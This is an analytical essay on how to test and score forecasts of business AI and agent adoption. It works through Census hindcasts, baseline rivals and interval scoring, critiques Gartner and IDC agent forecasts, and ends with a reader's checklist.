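The test will make a model look more accurate than it is if later information leaks into the earlier forecasts. This happens when a forecaster sets a ceiling of 40% because adoption has already reached 25%, then uses that ceiling in a forecast dated to when adoption was 5%. Trying ten models and reporting the one with the smallest errors is also a leak, because the outcomes determine the choice. One remedy is to set aside the last part of the series and test only the chosen model on it, once.

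The number of forecasts also overstates the evidence. If the cutoff moves two weeks at a time and each forecast looks 12 weeks ahead, neighbouring forecasts share ten of their 12 weeks, so one unexpected event causes errors in several consecutive forecasts. Dividing the length of the test period by the forecast distance gives a rough count of the independent tests.

### Three rivals to beat

The simplest rival is a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest reading. The second adds the last year's growth in percentage points to that reading. The third extends a straight line through the logits (the log odds of use), which is equivalent to a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

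In McKinsey's surveys, the share of large organizations scaling agents was 27% in 2025 and 40% in 2026. For 2027, assuming no change gives 40%, adding another 13 points gives 53%, and extending a straight line in logits gives 55%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 70% gives 52%. The next survey may well rule out the no-change forecast, but it can't show whether the logistic curve is more accurate than simply adding 13 points, because those two forecasts differ by only one point.

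Firms' own plans can serve as a fourth rival where a survey asks about them.

### Scoring ranges and whole distributions

Coverage is the share of stated ranges that contain the outcome. If a forecaster gives twenty 90% ranges, about 18 should contain the outcome. If only 14 do, coverage is 70% and the ranges are probably too narrow. If the forecasts are independent, well-calibrated ranges would have coverage this low only about 1% of the time.

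Coverage is easy to cheat. Someone who gives a range of 0–100% nine times and an absurd range the tenth time will score a perfect 90%. A good score must also reward narrow ranges, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this for a whole distribution:

CRPS = average distance from the forecast values to the outcome − half the average distance between two values drawn at random from the forecast

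A lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster gives equal chances to adoption levels of 50%, 60% and 70%, while another gives equal chances to 58%, 60% and 62%.

| Outcome | Score of the wide forecast | Score of the narrow forecast | Score of a single figure, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 9.1 | 10 |

If the outcome is 70%, both sets of values are ten points away from it on average. Two random draws from the wide forecast are 8.9 points apart on average, and half of that distance is deducted, so the score is 10 − 4.4, or 5.6. The deduction for the narrow forecast is only 0.9, so its score is 9.1, which is worse because lower scores are better. The wide forecast therefore does better when the outcome is a surprise and worse when it isn't. Over many forecasts, forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe.

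When a forecast is a single number, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) equals the absolute error, so the same score can compare a full distribution with a simple rival such as a forecast of no change. For quantities that grow multiplicatively, such as the number of agents, it makes more sense to calculate the score on logarithms.

### A hindcast on the Census data

The Census Bureau's survey is the natural series for testing forecasts, because it is frequent and represents all US firms with employees. The Ramp index, which the St. Louis Fed publishes back to 2023, covers a longer period than either main version of the Census question, but it includes only Ramp's customers.

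The version about "any business function" ran for 24 surveys, from mid-November 2025 to early October 2026. The table uses the readings that Kent Applied lists. Each row shows forecasts made 12 weeks ahead from the date in the first column, using no later readings. Because the series is shorter than a year, the second rival repeats the last 12 weeks' growth instead of the last year's. The two curves use all the readings up to the forecast date. The model being tested is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 40%.

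| Last reading used (2026) | No change | Recent growth repeated | Straight line in logits | Logistic, 40% ceiling | Outcome 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 19 | 19.8% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 21.0% | 21.5% |
| May 3 | 19.5% | 21.5% | 21.1% | 21.0% | 21.8% |
| May 17 | 20.6% | 23.0% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| May 31 | 20.6% | 22.3% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| June 14 | 20.6% | 22.1% | 22.2% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
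| June 28 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| July 12 | 21.5% | 23.2% | 23.1% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| Average error, in points | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | |

The S-curve easily beat the no-change forecast but lost to the other two rivals. Both curves were too low every time because growth sped up. Adoption rose by 2.5 points in the 22 weeks before April 19 and by 4.8 points in the 24 weeks after it. The lower ceiling increased the error by slowing the curve's growth just as actual growth was speeding up.

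The survey's design may have made forecasts that repeat recent growth somewhat more accurate. The Bureau returns to the same group of businesses every 12 weeks, as Willison explains, so these forecasts mostly compare each group with itself. A group that happens to use more AI than the others therefore distorts them less.

The ranges also did badly. The 90% ranges given by the standard regression formula around the line in logits contained the outcome in only four of the seven cases, though one miss was by less than a tenth of a point. The formula assumes that the growth rate never changes. The range from July 12 was 22.1% to 24.2%, and the outcome was 24.6%.

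These seven forecasts provide only two independent tests, because just two non-overlapping 12-week periods fit between April 19 and October 4. On the forecasts for those two periods, the line in logits had an average error of 0.95 points and repeated growth had 1.1, which reverses their order in the table. Sampling error is around 0.3 points per reading, so the hindcast isn't enough to determine which of the two is better. It does give reasonable evidence against the no-change forecast and a reason to be cautious about the forecast ranges.

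The older version, about AI used "in producing goods or services", ran for just over two years, long enough for one test a year ahead. The first survey, in September 2023, gave 3.7%. Allen reports that adoption grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies about 5.7% in September 2024 and 9.6% a year later. Based on the first two figures, the forecasts for September 2025 are 5.7% from no change, 7.7% from repeated growth, 8.5% from the logistic curve with a 40% ceiling, and 8.7% from the line in logits. All four are again too low, and this time the line in logits is closest.

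The full record of two-week readings under the old question would allow about seven separate tests of 12-week forecasts, but still only one of a one-year forecast. Two hits in two independent tests are weak evidence of good coverage. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time has an 81% chance of two hits, but one whose ranges contain it only 70% of the time still has a 49% chance. Twenty independent tests take more than four and a half years at 12 weeks each, and twenty years at a year each. Researchers who study costs address this by pooling dozens of technologies. A forecaster of AI adoption could pool industries or countries, but a single new model can cause forecast errors in all of them at once.

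### A Census forecast that lost its question

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) extrapolated the old series in advance, fitting straight lines to the data from September 2023 to August 2024. If the trends continued, 25% of firms with 250 or more employees would use AI after another six years, and 25% of firms with one to four employees would after about 15 years.

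The line for large firms rose 0.11 points every two weeks and stood at 7.8% when the data ended. At that rate it would have reached about 10.8% in September 2025, but the actual figure was around 12%. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg finds that the trend for all firms steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around late August 2024, about when the data ended. He chose that date by searching for the best fit, and he calls the result exploratory.

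Nobody can grade the rest of that forecast, because the Bureau stopped asking the question in November 2025. The October 2026 figure, which shows 41% of large firms using AI, comes from a broader question. A forecast should therefore include a rule for what happens if its measure changes. For example, the forecast could expire, or the grader could use the last reading under the old wording.

Choosing a data source in advance matters just as much. A forecast that half of US businesses would use AI by September 2026 came true in Ramp's data but not in the Census data. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that Ramp's figure for that month was 55.9%. The Census figure was 23.8%.

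Even the date of a reading can be ambiguous. The U.S. Census Bureau gives 19.8% for May 3, 2026, while Kent Applied lists 19.5% for that date and 19.8% for April 19. The Bureau dates each reading by the last day it collected answers, and Kent Applied uses the last day of the two weeks the question asked about. The 0.3-point difference is more than a third of the average error of the best rule in the table.

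### How the published forecasts of agents stand

Gartner and IDC, research firms that sell technology advice, have published forecasts specifically about agents. Gartner (June 2025) forecast how many agent projects companies would cancel, and Gartner (August 2025) forecast how many applications would contain agents. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (December 2025) made a forecast for the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies.

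| Forecast | Issued | Can outsiders check it? | Standing on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: 40% of enterprise applications will have task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% | August 26, 2025 | Only by choosing a list of applications themselves | Due in under four weeks, with no public count to settle it |
| Gartner: companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 | June 25, 2025 | No, because no register of projects exists | Open for another year |
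| IDC: agent use at Global 2000 companies will grow tenfold by 2027 | December 10, 2025 | No, because the unit and the starting level are missing | Open |

#### Applications with agents

Gartner's August release gives the forecast as "forty percent" in its opening but "up to 40%" in a later passage, and the second version would be true even if the share were 6%. Gartner also edited the release on September 5. The original version (Gartner, 2025) set the deadline as "by 2026", which could mean the start of that year, and said agents "will drive" about 30% of enterprise application revenue. The edited version says "by the end of 2026" and calls the revenue figure a best case. IT-Online's copy of the early text says "almost every" enterprise application would have an AI assistant by the end of 2025, where the release now says "most". These edits make the forecast clearer and more cautious, but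 the update notice gives only its date, so a grader needs a saved copy to know what changed.

The forecast is also hard to reconcile with Gartner's prediction two months earlier that 33% of enterprise software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. "Task-specific agents" may be a looser category than "agentic AI", but Gartner doesn't explain the difference in either release.

In a rough comparison, the 40% forecast was above all three simple rivals, though not absurdly so. Gartner put the share at less than 1% in 2024 and less than 5% in August 2025. If the true figures were 1% and 5%, a year apart, continued growth of four percentage points a year gives about 10% for the end of 2026, and a straight line in logits gives about 32%. The comparison is rough because Gartner gave only upper limits for the starting points and the two definitions may differ.

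Surveys of organizations can't settle whether the forecast came true. Gartner later found that 22% of organizations had scaled AI across several business units or put AI first, but an application can contain an agent that no customer has switched on. Conversely, some vendors relabel chatbots and older automation as agents, which Gartner calls "agent washing". In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents were genuine. If relabelled products count, the forecast could come true without any new agents.

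An outsider could still run a fair test by trying the 200 best-selling enterprise applications in January 2027 and counting those with an agent that completes at least three actions without step-by-step instructions. With 200 applications, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, small enough to distinguish 40% from 20%.

#### Cancelled projects

The forecast of cancellations has a clearer deadline, but it doesn't specify whether the denominator is the projects under way in June 2025 or every project that begins before the end of 2027. A company that starts many small trials and drops most of them will have a high cancellation rate and may still use agents heavily. Gartner also names the causes (rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls), so a strict grader would have to exclude projects that stopped for other reasons, such as a merger.

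Even an exact count of canceled agent projects would need to be compared with the cancellation rate for companies' other new software projects. If that rate is also 40%, the forecast doesn't distinguish agents from other software. Gartner's releases don't include this rate. They also don't attach a probability to any of the forecasts, so there is no way to score how confident Gartner was.

#### Tenfold use

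IDC forecasts a tenfold rise in agent use by 2027 but doesn't say what it counts as use or which year the rise starts from. It can't be counting the share of companies with agents, since IDC also reports that 40% of US enterprises already had them in production, and a tenfold rise would bring that to 400%. It could be counting agents or the actions they take. "By 2027" is also ambiguous in the same way as Gartner's original wording.

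IDC's longer forecast is more specific. It projects over one billion active agents in 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025, which implies about 25 million in 2025 and 2.5-fold annual growth. The agents would take 217 billion actions and use 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day, at a cost of over $68 billion a year. If the unit is tokens, each action uses only about 17, or roughly a dozen words, and a million tokens cost about $50, more than 70 times the $0.68 that Ramp's customers paid on average in September 2026. If the unit is calls to a model, the numbers are more plausible, but then the forecast doesn't give the number of tokens. Quick calculations like these, using only published figures, can show that a forecast isn't ready to be graded.

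The 2025 baseline comes from IDC's own model, so only IDC could say whether use has grown tenfold. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus usually avoid this problem by naming in advance the source that will settle each question. Neither Gartner's releases nor IDC's article names such a source.

### What the forecaster sells

IDC tells technology vendors in its article that "the time to act is now". Gartner, in its August release, gives software executives three to six months to set a strategy for agents. In both of its releases, Gartner directs clients to a longer report and advertises its conferences. A forecast of rapid change makes this advice seem more urgent, so readers have some reason to suspect the numbers are too high.

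The cancellation forecast shows that pessimism can sell advice too, since a company worried about joining the 40% that fail has just as much reason to buy it. Firms may have an incentive to publish striking numbers in either direction, because "adoption will grow about as fast as last year" makes a poor headline even when it is the best forecast. This doesn't prove that commercial interest changed any of these figures. Both firms also have reputations to protect, though a forecast that nobody can score puts those reputations at little risk.

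Forecasts like these can look like measurements when other papers reuse them. Gupta and Kumar, for example, used Gartner's 40% as the upper bound for growth in their model of occupations. Gartner's forecast could also help bring about the result it predicts, if vendors add agents because they have read that their competitors will.

### A checklist for a reader

A reader can put these questions to any adoption forecast:

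1. Does it name the population, the test of use and the exact date, so that two strangers would grade it the same way?
2. Which published source will settle it, and what happens if that source changes its question?
3. Do all the past readings come from one wording and one kind of sample?
4. Does the forecast concern having agents, or the amount of work they do without approval?
5. Where does the ceiling come from, and how far does the forecast move if the ceiling is higher or lower?
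6. What do no change, last year's growth and a straight line in logits predict for the same date? If the forecast is far from all three, what evidence explains the gap?
7. Has the forecaster run a hindcast with only the data available at each date? How many of the tests didn't overlap?
8. Is there a 90% range or a probability, and how often have the forecaster's earlier ranges contained the outcome?
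9. If the forecast multiplies several trends, could one mistake affect them all?
10. Do the published figures agree when you divide one by another?
11. What does the forecaster sell, and has anyone graded their previous forecasts?
12. Have you saved a dated copy?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, nobody can grade the forecast, and it shouldn't go into a model as if it were data. If the only "no" is to the seventh or eighth question, the forecast may still be useful, but the simple rivals should get at least as much weight.
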